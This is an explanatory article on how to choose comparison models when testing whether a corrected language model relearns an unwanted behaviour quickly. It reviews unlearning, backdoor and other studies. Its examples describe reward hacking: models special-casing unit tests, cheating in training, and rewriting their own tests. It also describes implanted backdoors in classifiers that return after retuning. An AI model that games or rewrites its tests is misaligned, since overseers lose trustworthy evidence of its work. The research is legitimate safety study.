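# Choosing comparison models for relearning-speed tests of corrected language models

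## What relearning speed is supposed to show

In a relearning test, the tester takes a language model whose developers have trained it out of an unwanted behaviour, trains it on that behaviour again, and records how fast the behaviour returns. Researchers often take a quick return as evidence that the earlier training hid the behaviour without removing it. To support that inference, they need to compare the result with how fast some other model would have learned the same behaviour, but they don't agree on which model to use.

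A model might learn to write code by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores its answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score comes from unit tests, short checks that run the code on sample inputs. On problems it cannot solve, the model starts to special-case the tests, writing code that recognises the sample inputs and returns the expected outputs. This is a form of reward hacking, scoring well on a task's grader without doing the task. The developers notice and train the model on honest solutions until the special-casing stops. Later, someone trains it on a small batch of code that contains the hack, and the model starts special-casing tests again after a few updates (an update, or step, is one adjustment of the model's weights).

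That case is an illustration, but He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, ran the whole cycle on a simpler kind of cheating. They trained the open model GPT-OSS-20B on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, most with a planted hint that pointed to a wrong answer. Afterwards, the hint flipped 70.3% of the answers the model otherwise got right. Training on 1,000 honestly worked answers cut that rate to 5.9%, and training on 2,000 more cheating examples raised it to 35.5%.

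Whether that counts as fast relearning depends on the comparison. The original model already followed the hint 26.1% of the time before it was trained to cheat, and 70.3% of the time after the first 2,000 training examples. If the two rounds of training were comparable, the corrected model relearned more slowly than the original model learned.

### Suppression and removal

When the special-casing stops, what the model learned may have been suppressed or removed. If it was suppressed, it is still in the weights, and a little further training can bring the behaviour back. If it was removed, it is no longer in the weights, and relearning it takes as much training as learning it the first time. A corrected model, meaning one that learned something unwanted and was then trained until it stopped showing it, can be in either state or somewhere between, and its outputs may be the same in every case.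 A tester who finds no special-casing in ten thousand coding problems knows what the model does now, but very little about what a week of further training would do.

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small networks on sequences from an artificial grammar and then continued training on sequences that used only half of its rules. The deleted rules soon all but vanished from the networks' output, but the networks still interpreted a deleted rule correctly when it appeared in their input. They lost that ability only after orders of magnitude more training. Their output looked much the same before and after this loss, but their relearning speed changed. Soon after the suppression, a network regained most levels of the grammar much faster than a fresh network learned them. From the latest checkpoints, only the top level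 kept that advantage. The relearning result comes from a single run, but it illustrates the appeal of the test, which may distinguish networks whose outputs look alike.

Much of the other controlled evidence comes from unlearning, which is training meant to make a model act as if it had never seen certain data. The data whose influence should go is the forget set, and the data on which performance should stay the same is the retain set. Three methods recur:

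- Gradient difference raises the model's prediction error on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set.
- NPO (negative preference optimization) treats the forget-set answers as rejected answers and lowers their probability relative to the starting model, with a push that weakens as the probability falls.
- RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) steers the model's internal activations on forget-set text towards a random direction and holds those on retain-set text near their original values.

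Ordinary safety training is meant only to teach the model to refuse. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), models trained to refuse stopped giving the target answers sooner than unlearned models did, but they recovered those answers almost fully within a few steps of retraining. The unlearned models recovered less.

*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) states the usual inference: "A secret that returns in one gradient step was not removed." The conclusion may well be right here, because a probe (a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations) still found the secret every time. But the step count is weaker support than it looks. The edited model needed one step to give the secret with over 90% probability, while the unedited model, which had held the secret all along, needed two. The step count must therefore depend on something besides how much of the secret is left.

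### Savings

The idea behind the test is from 1885. The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus learned lists of nonsense syllables until he could recite them, waited, and then learned them again. He measured what he had retained by the effort he saved the second time:

savings = (original cost − relearning cost) / original cost

Savings are 0 if relearning takes as long as learning did, 0.5 if it takes half as long, and 1 if the learner still knows the whole list. The measure can pick up memory that a recall test misses, because a person who can recite nothing may still relearn quickly. *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure* (Murre and Chessa, 2022) gives some of Ebbinghaus’ figures. New lists took him 1,270 seconds on average to learn. Lists he had gone through 64 times the day before took 454 seconds, a saving of about 64%.

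Murre and Chessa also prove that if memory strength grows in proportion to study time, savings exactly equal the fraction of that strength that survives the delay, which explains the measure's appeal. If learning a list takes L seconds and a fraction f of the strength survives, the surviving strength is equivalent to fL seconds of study. Relearning therefore takes L − fL seconds, and savings equal f however well the person first learned the list. If the same held for the coding model, 60% savings would mean that 60% of the hack remained.

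The proof depends on the proportionality, which often doesn't hold in neural networks. The networks of Luo and colleagues first learned their grammar in jumps separated by long plateaus. With a learning curve like that, saving 60% of the steps could correspond to almost any amount of retained learning.

Ebbinghaus also had to account for people getting better at memorising syllables in general, because a simple comparison would count that improvement as memory of a particular list. He therefore practised for a long time before the experiment began. A corrected language model gets a great deal of practice between first learning and relearning, and the tester usually cannot move all of it to before the model first learns the material.

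### Three measures of speed

Counting steps to a threshold is closest to Ebbinghaus's method. Luo and colleagues counted training steps until deleted rules made up 45% of the output at a given level of the grammar, compared with 50% under the full grammar. The result is a number of training steps, which people can budget for. But it depends on the threshold chosen, and a run that never reaches the threshold gives only a lower bound on the steps needed.

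A tester can instead fix the amount of training and record the gain. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) applies this to models whose reasoning had broken down after a later stage of training. It set a rule in advance that if five updates closed three-quarters of the gap to a comparison model, the reasoning had been suppressed rather than lost. The number of updates matters because the test can't distinguish between models if none has had time to improve or if all have reached the top score.

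Averaging the gain over several early updates makes the result less dependent on the choice of a single update. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) uses average performance over updates 1 to 8, minus performance before the first update. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, averages the gains after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 updates. Subtracting the starting score prevents a higher starting score from counting directly as learning, but models that start at different levels may still learn at different rates.

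The same advantage can look quite different in different units. Zhou taught invented facts to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, let later training weaken them, and compared relearning them with learning facts whose names and answers the model had seen but never paired. The early-window advantage was 0.177 nats (a unit of log-odds) and was positive in all three training runs. The advantage was about 0.69 of an update when measured by the number of updates needed to reach a 90% probability, or about 18% of the nearly four updates that a wholly new fact required.

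### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a coding model takes 100 steps to learn to special-case tests at an agreed rate. Its developers correct it, and in a relearning test it reaches the same rate in 40 steps. Its savings are (100 − 40) / 100, or 60%.

A control model starts from the same base model and trains on the same problems, in the same format and for the same number of steps, but with the loophole closed, so it never practises the hack. Building such a control is feasible, since *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes 103 coding problems on which models can earn reward by hardcoding the expected outputs, and a patched copy for training models that do not hack. Suppose the control needs 50 steps to learn the hack when the tester first teaches it.

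The corrected model needed 60 fewer steps than the original 100, but the control, which had no history of hacking, needed 50 fewer. The savings specific to the hack are therefore 10 steps, which is 20% of the control's 50 steps but 10% of the original 100. A percentage like this means little without its denominator, and Zhou's 18% uses a different one, the training needed to learn wholly new facts. If the control had needed only 35 steps, the corrected model would have been slower than a model with no hack to remember, but its savings relative to its own first learning would still have been 60%.

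### What makes relearning fast or slow

At least five things can move the 40 and the 50 in the example:

- a trace of the target left in the weights
- practice on related material
- general learning ability
- damage done by the correction
- the relearning recipe, meaning the data, the learning rate and the rest of the training set-up.

Testers use relearning speed to look for a trace of the lost skill, and that trace can be large. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained chess models on games but withheld the training signal for replies to check. They compared these with models that had learned to answer check and then lost the skill, either through unlearning or because the signal stopped. From the same starting score, the never-taught models needed 5 to 20 times as much data to reach the target level.

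For reward hacking, the closest result comes from uncorrected models. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained models on about 15,600 worked solutions, 1.2% of which contained cheating. The models hardly cheated afterwards, but several began cheating within about 100 steps of reinforcement learning. The same models did not do so without the earlier training, and this comparison makes the speed informative.

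Related practice can produce large savings even with no trace of earlier training on the skill being tested. Marosi and Antal's chess models that were never taught the skill reached the target with less than 1% of the data that a fresh network needed, or 3.1% to 7.5% counting the steps spent restarting the optimizer. Either way, they saved over 90%. They had already learned from the rest of the games how the pieces move and much about which moves are good.

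General learning ability can speed up learning even when the target is arbitrary. The same researchers withheld the signal for capital cities from a web-text model with 7 billion parameters, then taught it a scrambled list that paired countries with the wrong capitals. The model needed 12 times as much data to learn this list as to learn the true one. By their figures, that was still only about a tenth to a sixth of the data needed to learn the scrambled list from scratch. Memory of the list cannot explain this difference, because the researchers made up the pairings.

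Damage to a model mostly slows relearning, which can be mistaken for evidence of removal. He and colleagues used a gradient-difference method to cut the hint-following rate of the smaller model Qwen3-4B to 0.6%, but the model then answered only 0.7% of the hinted questions correctly. It had largely stopped giving usable answers, so a slow return to hint-following would not show that the behavior had been removed. Luo and colleagues found a milder version of this effect at the lowest level of their grammar. A fresh network learns those rules in very few steps, but the fine-tuned network took longer because it first had to undo the suppression.

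The retraining recipe alone can determine the result of a relearning test. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, the model recovered the secret after one step of training on it, but not after fifty steps on background text from the same domain. Some recipes also increase the behaviour in models that were never corrected. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) reports that harmless fine-tuning made corrected models follow misleading cues more often, but it did the same to the original model. After the experimenters subtracted that rise, the relapse in the Gemma models was within the noise.

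In reinforcement learning, the reward itself can cause a behaviour to return. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, gave two small models write access to their own tests. The models tried to rewrite the tests, failed, and turned to honest solutions after about ten steps, though no one had trained them to stop rewriting. From about step 25, they went back to rewriting the tests, using a method that worked. They went back sooner when the experimenters let fewer correct solutions count towards the updates.

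### Four views on the comparison

One view is that the right comparison is a never-trained model, ideally one retrained from the same starting point without the target data. Another is that this leaves too much uncontrolled, and that an exposure-matched control is better because it gets the same tasks, formats, vocabulary and number of steps, with only the target left out. Researchers who worry more about damage and skill want a capability-matched control, equal to the corrected model in general performance. They also want to try the test on known cases first, as *Compared to What?* (2026) does with models in which a fact is present, absent or merely suppressed. The most sceptical view is that no available baseline is reliable enough to infer from relearning speed what the weights still hold.

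## The view that a never-trained model is the right comparison

On this view, a correction that really removes what a model learned from certain data should leave it like a model that was never trained on those data. It should then pick up the behaviour no faster than the never-trained model would, so relearning is suspicious only if it is faster than that. Suppose a corrected coding model goes back to special-casing tests after 40 training steps. That would be suspicious if a never-trained model needed 400 steps, but not if it also needed 40.

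Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, gave this idea a precise form for image classifiers. Their definition covers anything that someone might compute from a network's weights w, which they call a readout function f. Let D be all the training data, D_r the part to keep, and S the procedure meant to remove the rest. For a given readout, S succeeds if

KL( P(f(S(w)) | D) ‖ P(f(S₀(w)) | D_r) ) = 0

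The first distribution gives the readout's results for networks that were trained on all the data and then corrected. The second gives its results for networks trained without the forgotten data. S₀ may alter those networks too, but it cannot use the forgotten data. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only if they are the same. The definition compares distributions because training involves chance, so even two networks trained without the forgotten data will differ.

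Relearning speed is one such readout. A tester trains the weights by a fixed recipe and counts the steps. Golatkar and colleagues prove that the divergence for any readout is at most the divergence between the weights. So if corrected weights are statistically indistinguishable from never-trained ones, relearning speeds must match under every recipe. A reliable difference in speed therefore rules out removal in this strict sense. Equal speeds prove much less, because they cover only one readout and one recipe.

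The definition also allows for what a model can work out without the forgotten data. Golatkar and colleagues give the example of a set of face photographs, where anyone can guess that the forgotten photographs show people with two eyes, so guessing this is not a sign of memory. Only information beyond what the kept data supply should count as memory, and a never-trained model shows how much the kept data supply.

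### Relearning time as a ratio

Golatkar and colleagues measured relearning time as the number of epochs, or passes through the forgotten images, a network needed to bring its loss down to a fixed threshold. They pretrained small networks on a related set of images, fine-tuned them on ten classes, and then tried to remove either a whole class or 100 images from one class. One simple method raised the loss on the forgotten class until the network got every image in it wrong. A network retrained without that class also got every image wrong, so the removal looked perfect when judged by accuracy. But the corrected network relearned the class very quickly. Networks corrected with the researchers' own methods, which add noise to the weights, took longer to relearn, closer to the time needed by a network that had never seen the data.

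When the forgotten data were only 100 images from a class, a network never trained on them still classified most of them correctly. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, it misclassified 19.3% of them. A corrected network that gets such images right may have learned the class from other examples.

Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues (2022), in *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning*, turned the comparison into a single number, the anamnesis index:

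AIN = rt(M_u, M_orig, α) / rt(M_s, M_orig, α)

Here rt is the number of training steps a model needs to come within α% of the original model's accuracy on the forgotten classes. M_u is the unlearned model, and M_s is a model trained from scratch on the kept data. The researchers suggest setting α to 5 to 10%, because some unlearned models regained most of their accuracy in a few steps but took a very long time to recover the rest. The goal is an index near 1. Much lower values mean the model still contains information about the forgotten classes, and much higher values suggest that unlearning changed the weights so drastically that the change is detectable.

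In terms of Ebbinghaus's formula, 1 − AIN is the savings relative to a never-trained model. On CIFAR-10 with one forgotten class, one of Chundawat and colleagues' methods scored an AIN of 0.11, or savings of 89%. Their better method trains a fresh network on the old network's outputs and filters out examples that resemble the forgotten class. It scored 0.81, or savings of 19%.

The index becomes unreliable when the never-trained model learns very fast. With two other network designs, LeNet and ResNet9, the better method scored 211 and 212 on CIFAR-10 because the never-trained networks reached the target in a single epoch. Damage may also have contributed, since the unlearned ResNet9's accuracy on the classes it was meant to keep had fallen from 84.8% to 56.8%.

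A fast never-trained model can also make a complete failure look like a success. On a set of house-number photographs, the weaker method left LeNet 89.7% accurate on the class it was supposed to forget, higher than the original network's 81.4%. Yet its index was exactly 1, the ideal score, probably because both it and the never-trained model needed only the shortest time the researchers could record. A tester who uses this ratio should first check that the never-trained model learns slowly enough for faster relearning to be measurable.

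### Implanted backdoors

A never-trained model is most informative when nothing else in its training leads towards the target. Backdoors nearly meet this condition. To implant one in an image classifier, an attacker adds a pattern, called a trigger, to some training images and gives them a label the attacker has chosen. The classifier then works normally except on images that contain the trigger. The attack success rate is the share of triggered images to which the classifier assigns the attacker's label.

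In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) took classifiers that several methods had cleaned of backdoors and retuned them for five epochs on 1,000 images. Most of these images were harmless, and the number containing the trigger was less than 1% of the number used to implant the backdoor. Two leading methods, one that prunes the network (ANP) and one that fine-tunes it (FST), had made the attack success rate very low, but retuning brought it back to about 82% and 85% on average. The rate stayed low after the same retuning in clean models, which had never learned the backdoor.

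The comparison with clean models makes this result persuasive. Without it, the result might only show that five epochs are enough to teach any classifier the trigger. Training on ordinary photographs teaches a network almost nothing about the link between an arbitrary pattern and an arbitrary label, so general knowledge of images is a poor explanation for the gap. However, an exposure-matched control would have learned a different trigger, and the clean models had learned none. Reward hacking is a harder case because a base model may already do some of it.

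Min and colleagues also tested exact purification, in which the defender knows the trigger and trains the network on triggered images with their correct labels. The backdoor's success rate in these networks also stayed low after retuning, and the researchers treat them as the standard for practical methods. But unlike the clean networks, these had been trained to ignore the trigger. That training could explain their slow relearning even if part of the backdoor remained.

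### Matching an oracle's outputs

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct support for this view in language models, in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained small models from scratch, so they knew all of each model's training data. In one experiment, the target for removal was Korean. A reference model with 100 million parameters was trained on a billion tokens (word fragments) of English and a billion of Korean. The never-trained model, which they call the oracle, had the same design but was trained on only the English. In the other experiment, the targets were multiplication and division. A 300-million-parameter reference model was trained on ordinary English text and problems in all four arithmetic operations, while its oracle's training data left out multiplication and division.

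The researchers then gave the reference model an idealised correction. They trained it to reproduce the oracle's output probabilities on both the kept and the forgotten material until the two models' outputs agreed almost perfectly. No practical unlearning method has an oracle to copy, so this is about as good as a correction of outputs can get. The researchers trained a second student the same way, starting from random weights.

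That gave them three models with nearly the same outputs, but only the student made from the reference model had ever learned the target. They trained all three on the target for 500 steps, at ten learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.001. The student made from the reference model relearned quickly, while the oracle and the random-weight student both learned slowly, at about the same pace. This held at every learning rate, and also when the researchers took the best result at each step from all ten rates, as an attacker free to choose the rate would.

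The students began from different weights, and only one set already encoded the target. Their outputs matched, so differences in output cannot explain the gap. Copying alone cannot explain it either, because the random-weight student went through it and still learned slowly.

The language comparison has a weakness, though, because the reference model had read two billion tokens and the oracle only one billion. A model with twice as much training might learn a new language faster even if it remembered none of it. The random-weight student partly answers this objection. Its copying stage included plenty of Korean text as well as English, though it was trained only to match the predictions of an oracle that knew no Korean, and it still learned Korean at about the oracle's pace. But the total amounts of training were still unequal, because the student made from the reference model had by then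 been through the text twice, once in pretraining and once while copying, and the random-weight student only once.

The arithmetic experiment handles this problem better. The reference model and the oracle both trained for 1,000 steps on about 100 million tokens each, and the researchers replaced the oracle's missing problems with more English text. The gap in relearning speed remained, so it does not depend on a difference in the amount of pretraining. However, judging from the proportions in the training mix, the oracle saw about half as many arithmetic problems as the reference model. Some of the reference model's advantage could therefore come from familiarity with arithmetic problems in general, which is the concern behind exposure matching.

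Lee and colleagues also varied how much of the old weights survived. They took models that an unlearning method had already suppressed and blended in random noise:

θ_perturbed = (1 − α)θ_suppressed + αβN

Here N is the noise, β sets its scale, and α sets how far the weights move from their old values. They then repaired each damaged model by training it on the suppressed model's outputs. They stopped once it had regained at least 95% of the suppressed model's performance on the kept material, or had gone through the pretraining data once. Larger values of α made relearning slower. The effect was noticeable at α = 0.2 for Korean, but only at about α = 0.55 for multiplication and division.

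This is good evidence for a trace in the weights, because relearning slowed as the researchers destroyed more of what could hold one. The repair stage makes damage a less likely explanation, though it does not exclude it. The researchers also scored each model on a scale with two fixed points:

robustness = (P_repaired − P_suppressed) / (P_oracle − P_suppressed)

P is performance on the target after relearning. The score is 0 for a model that relearns as well as the suppressed one and 1 for a model that relearns as little as the oracle. Unlike the anamnesis index, this scale has a reference point for suppression as well as for removal. If those two points lie close together, the tester can see before scoring any other model that the test cannot distinguish suppression from removal.

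### Which never-trained model?

Researchers use "never-trained" and its synonyms for models with very different histories. The choice of model determines what the comparison can rule out.

| Comparison model | What it shares with the corrected model | What else could make the corrected model faster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checkpoint from before the behaviour | All training up to that point | Anything the model learned later, including during the correction |
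| Model retrained from a common checkpoint without the target data | The checkpoint and the other later stages | Practice with the target's format and vocabulary, and extra training steps |
| Model pretrained on filtered data | The architecture and the rest of the data | Harmless related material that the filter took out along with the target |
| Random weights | The architecture only | Everything the model has ever learned |

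Developers often already have the checkpoint from before the behaviour appeared, so it is the easiest comparison model to use. Comparing against it is essentially Ebbinghaus's original method. In the invented coding example, that method gave savings of 60%, while the comparison with the control gave only 20%. The trace left in the same corrected model therefore seems large or small depending on the comparison.

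Using a randomly initialized network as the comparison exaggerates savings far more. A tester who compared Marosi and Antal's never-taught chess models with such a network would wrongly conclude that the models had retained a skill they never had.

Filtering the target out of the pretraining data comes closest to the ideal of a model that never saw it. Lee and colleagues' oracles are trained this way. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) uses filtering to build tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and models built this way could also serve as comparison models. However, pretraining a second model is expensive, and Lee and colleagues consider precise filtering impractical at the scale of modern pretraining data. If the filter misses some of the target, the comparison model will have been trained on it, and if the filter removes too much, the model will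 also lack harmless knowledge that would have helped it learn.

Retraining from a shared checkpoint takes less compute, but the checkpoint may already contain the target. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem with image classifiers in *Suppression or Deletion*. They took a model pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a large photograph collection, fine-tuned it on ten classes, and then applied twelve methods for forgetting one of those classes. One method was to return to the pretrained model and fine-tune it without that class. Many researchers would accept the resulting model as never-trained.

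Their test restores the forgotten class without any relearning. They used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that splits a layer's activity into separate features, to find the features specific to the class. They then pushed those features in the corrected model towards their values in the original model, and past them, and checked whether the classifier recognised the class again. On photographs of birds, the intervention raised the retrained model's score from 0% to 99.6% at the best layer. On photographs of gas pumps, from a different dataset, the score rose from 0% to 99.0%. A method that resets whole layers stayed at 0% throughout.

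Jang and colleagues conclude that retraining from a pretrained checkpoint only suppresses a class, because the features from pretraining survive. That is a fair conclusion about whether the model can still represent birds. But the retrained model never saw the bird photographs in the fine-tuning set, so it is a legitimate control for measuring what those photographs left behind. Used this way, its 99.6% is the score to expect from a model with no trace of them, and the 100% that three of the unlearning methods reached on the bird photographs is no evidence against those methods. The intervention also imports values from the original model, so it may supply some of the ability that it appears to uncover. Steering features is a different operation from relearning, but in both cases a tester has to decide whether "never trained" covers pretraining or only fine-tuning.

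A model retrained without its reward-hacking episodes may still have been pretrained on a lot of code that games its tests. It would therefore be a suitable control for measuring what reinforcement learning added, but a poor one for testing whether the model knows how to hack.

### Slower than a model that never learned

On the strict definition, a corrected model that has lost the target should relearn it at the never-trained model's speed. Slower relearning also departs from that standard, and it does occur. In *UNO*, Mandal and Gottwald (2025) tested unlearning in image generators. One set of generators had to forget the digit 1 in MNIST (handwritten digits), and another had to forget male faces in CelebA (celebrity photographs). They then trained each generator for 50 steps on 20 forgotten images and measured the change in the share of its output that belonged to the forgotten class.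 They divided this by the corresponding change in a generator trained only on the kept data. The ratio measures gain after a fixed amount of training, so values above 1 mean faster relearning than the never-trained model's, unlike with the anamnesis index.

On MNIST, all six unlearned generators recovered less than the never-trained one, with ratios from 0 to 0.32. On CelebA, all four recovered more, with ratios from 1.33 to 1.53. Mandal and Gottwald infer that their methods removed the digit, while the male faces remained latent in the weights.

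The inference about the digit is less secure than the one about the faces. A generator cannot hold less of the digit than one that never saw it, so if its ratio is 0.3, something else must have slowed its relearning. Damage explains the ratio of exactly 0, which came from plain gradient ascent, because that method ruined the generator and its images were no longer recognisable as digits. But three generators with ratios between 0.27 and 0.29 still produced images close to the original quality. In their case, the unlearning more likely pushed the weights away from the digit, so that relearning had to undo the push first, as Luo and colleagues found at the lowest level of their grammar. Such a generator could still contain a trace of the digit that the slow relearning conceals.

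The results also depend heavily on the never-trained generators. Mandal and Gottwald ran each relearning test once, with 128 generated images per measurement, so the differences between methods on the same dataset mean little. All four CelebA ratios are above 1, but they share the same never-trained result as their denominator. If that generator happened to learn slowly in its one run, all four ratios would rise together. Repeating the test with several random seeds is therefore at least as important for the never-trained model as for the corrected ones. Mandal and Gottwald left the comparison out for their largest generator because training a never-trained version from scratch would have cost too much.

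### Objections to the target itself

Some researchers doubt that a retrained model can define removal. Thudi, Jia and colleagues argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2022) that training on different datasets can produce the same model. If so, closeness to a retrained model does not establish whether the developer deleted anyone's data. This objection is serious for a company that has to prove deletion to a regulator, because the company must show what it did. It matters less in a relearning test, because the tester wants to know what the weights will do, and identical weights will relearn a behaviour equally fast whatever data produced them.

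A second difficulty comes from training in stages, which is how developers build most language models. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, show that the order of the stages affects the result of unlearning. Their proof concerns linear regression with more parameters than the data can pin down. One model trains on dataset A and then B, and another on B and then A, so they end up with slightly different weights. Both then go through the same gradient ascent, which raises their error on the same k forgotten examples. Let Δ₀ be the difference between their weights before unlearning. After t steps of size η the difference is

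Δ_t = (I + M)ᵗ Δ₀, where M = (2η/k) XᵀX

X holds the inputs of the forgotten examples. The gradient of a squared error is linear in the weights, so each step multiplies the difference between the two models' weights by the same matrix, which gives the formula. That matrix increases the difference in the directions that the forgotten examples span, so the two models' predictions move apart exponentially. After enough steps, they are too far apart for both models to be close to the same retrained model.

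The effect also appears in language models after few steps. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on the same four datasets, changing only the position of the safety data, which taught the models to refuse. They then used three methods to unlearn the refusals. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of refusing by 7.9 when the safety data had come first and by 0.18 when they had come last. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, unlearning was slowest when the safety data had come last.

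The proof covers only methods that use gradients from the forget set alone, such as gradient ascent and NPO. It does not apply to gradient difference or RMU, which also use data from the retain set. Yu and colleagues also compared the models' outputs but did not measure how fast they relearned. The proof shows that a correction method that ignores a model's history cannot reliably make it match a never-trained model. This is a fault in the method and does not make a never-trained model a bad comparison.

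The order of training stages does, however, affect how a tester should build the comparison. "The same data without the target" could describe several models, each trained on the remaining stages in a different order, and these may learn the target at different speeds. The natural choice is to keep the corrected model's sequence and omit only the stage that taught the behaviour. Developers can do this from their training records. Outside testers usually cannot, but they could train several models without the target, with the stages in different orders, and measure how much their learning speeds differ. If the corrected model's speed falls within that range, the unknown training order could explain it.

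## The view that the control must share everything except the target

A never-trained model differs from the corrected model in more than the target. When developers leave the special-casing episodes out of a coding model's training, the model also gets no training on the problems, test files and answer format in those episodes. If it then learns the hack slowly, part of the reason may be that the material is unfamiliar. The corrected model was trained on that material, so it may relearn faster even if the correction removed every trace of the hack. Lee and colleagues' arithmetic oracle had a mild form of this disadvantage, since it was trained on fewer arithmetic problems than the reference model.

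Researchers who take this view want an exposure-matched control, which is trained on related but harmless material. Any remaining difference in relearning speed should then come from the target.

The two views differ partly over what has to be removed. Under Golatkar and colleagues' definition, familiarity with a format is an influence of the forgotten data, so it has to be removed too. This standard is reasonable when someone has asked a company to delete their data. But a developer who wants to know whether a coding model can still cheat has no reason to care whether it also remembers the layout of the test files.

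Some evidence suggests that format matters. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* describes cases in which unlearned material came back after training on text that contained none of it. In one, researchers made a model unlearn a passage from a Harry Potter novel, then trained it on machine-written character descriptions containing only generic facts. The paper identifies syntax, the form of the sentences, as the hidden cause of such failures. If the right kind of sentence helps to bring a target back, a control that was never trained on such sentences starts at a disadvantage.

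### Forgotten pairs and new pairs

Psychologists who study human memory faced the same problem, and Thomas Nelson published a solution in 1971. Groninger and Groninger (1980), in *A comparison of recognition and savings as retrieval measures*, describe Nelson's method and repeat it with 35 students. Each student learned 20 pairs of a number and a noun, such as 17 and QUEEN. Two to four weeks later, the researchers tested which pairs the student could still recall or recognise. They left about half of the forgotten pairs as they were and shuffled the rest, so that each number went with a noun from another forgotten pair. The student had already seen all these numbers and nouns in the same task, so only the links in the shuffled pairs were new.

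After one more look at the list, the students recalled 38.3% of the old pairs and 25.3% of the new ones within eight seconds. These were pairs that they had neither recalled nor recognised just before. The gap was 7 points with no time limit and about 12 points on a recognition test. A comparison with new numbers and nouns would have been less clear, because the students might have done better on the old pairs just from knowing the words.

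*Two case studies of very long-term retention* (Maxcey, Shiffrin and colleagues, 2021) lists studies by Nelson in 1978 and MacLeod in 1988 among those that compare old pairs with new pairings. Maxcey and colleagues adapted the method for a co-author, Richard Atkinson, who had memorised lists of adjectives for his dissertation in 1954. Sixty-seven years later, he learned two lists in which half the words were in their original order and half were in a scrambled order. He correctly anticipated an average of 2.9 words per trial in the original order and 1.6 in the scrambled order. Maxcey and colleagues treat this result as an anecdote because it comes from one person and two sessions.

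Their second case is more useful for choosing a control. Denis Cousineau spent 74 hour-long sessions searching displays for certain shapes, then took up the task again 22 years later. He was still very good with the old shapes. He had to learn the search again for new shapes, but he did better than when he first learned the task, probably because he had learned how to do such tasks in general. Comparing his later performance on the old shapes with his own first sessions would have counted that general skill as memory of those shapes.

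### One fact with three histories

Zhou applied this kind of control to a language model. The experiment used 576 invented facts and Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model not yet trained as an assistant. Each fact answers a question about an entity, such as which element belongs to a place or person called Myrorak. There were six kinds of question, each with eight possible answers and twelve entities. Zhou dropped the 12.6% of candidate facts for which the model already ranked the intended answer first. Zhou used 384 of the remaining facts to choose settings and thresholds, and kept 192 untouched until the main test.

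The target is the link between a question and its answer, which Zhou calls a binding. For the fact that Myrorak's element is zoridium, the three training histories contain these statements, each in five wordings:

| History | First statement | Second statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learned | Myrorak's element is zoridium | Myrorak's registry code is R-alpha |
| Control | Myrorak's registry code is R-alpha | Dalooq's element is zoridium |
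| Wrong | Myrorak's element is queltrium | Myrorak's registry code is R-alpha |

Under the Control history, the model sees the name Myrorak, the word zoridium and sentences about elements, but never the statement that links Myrorak to zoridium. A model with the Learned history has practised answering the question about Myrorak's element, and that practice might help it learn any answer to the question, true or false. The Wrong history controls for this by giving the model the same practice with a false answer.

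Some facts are easier to learn than others, so Zhou rotated the roles. In the version with two histories, each fact was a Learned fact in one training run and a Control fact in its partner run. In the version with three, each fact took every role once across three runs. Each fact is therefore compared with itself in a different role. Each run also contains facts in every role, so if one run happens to produce a model that learns faster in general, the speedup applies to both sides of the comparison.

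A joint stopping rule kept one history from getting better training than another. Zhou saved the models only at a checkpoint where every run in a group passed the same checks. The models had to answer at least 90% of the Learned questions exactly, and at least 90% of the registry-code questions for the Control facts. They also had to favour the right answer clearly more for Learned facts than for Control facts. In the three-history version, they also had to give the taught false answer at least 90% of the time. Every group passed after 500 or 750 training steps.

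All the models then trained on the same stream of about 3,000 new facts, with no further training on the old ones. The Learned facts lost most of their advantage early in the stream and later regained some of it. Zhou ran the main test after 100 steps of the stream, when this advantage was near its lowest.

Relearning ran separately for each fact and each history, starting from the saved weights with a fresh optimizer. The optimizer is the part of the training software that turns errors into weight changes. It keeps running averages of past updates, so reusing the old one could have carried over some of the history that the test was meant to detect in the weights. Each update used the same two sentences about Myrorak and zoridium together, so the order of the data did not differ. Zhou measured progress on prompts with different wording, so memorising the two sentences would not be enough.

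### The savings score

For each fact, the model gives a probability to each of the eight possible answers. If p is the share that goes to the right one, its log-odds are

L = ln( p / (1 − p) )

For a history h and u relearning updates, the gain and its early average are

g_h(u) = L_h(u) − L_h(0)

G_h = [ g_h(1) + g_h(2) + g_h(4) + g_h(8) + g_h(16) ] / 5

The savings for one fact are G_Learned − G_Control, and the result is the mean over all 192 facts. This is a difference-in-differences estimator. Computing each gain removes that history's starting level, and subtracting one gain from the other removes whatever both histories gain from two sentences about Myrorak. Suppose the log-odds for one fact start at 0.4 under Learned and average 2.6 over the five measurements, while under Control they start at 0 and average 2.0. The gains are 2.2 and 2.0, so the savings are 0.2.

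The later measurements are spaced widely to keep the emphasis on early learning, which suits these facts because the model learns them quickly. The difference in probability between the two histories was largest near the second update and had almost disappeared by the sixteenth.

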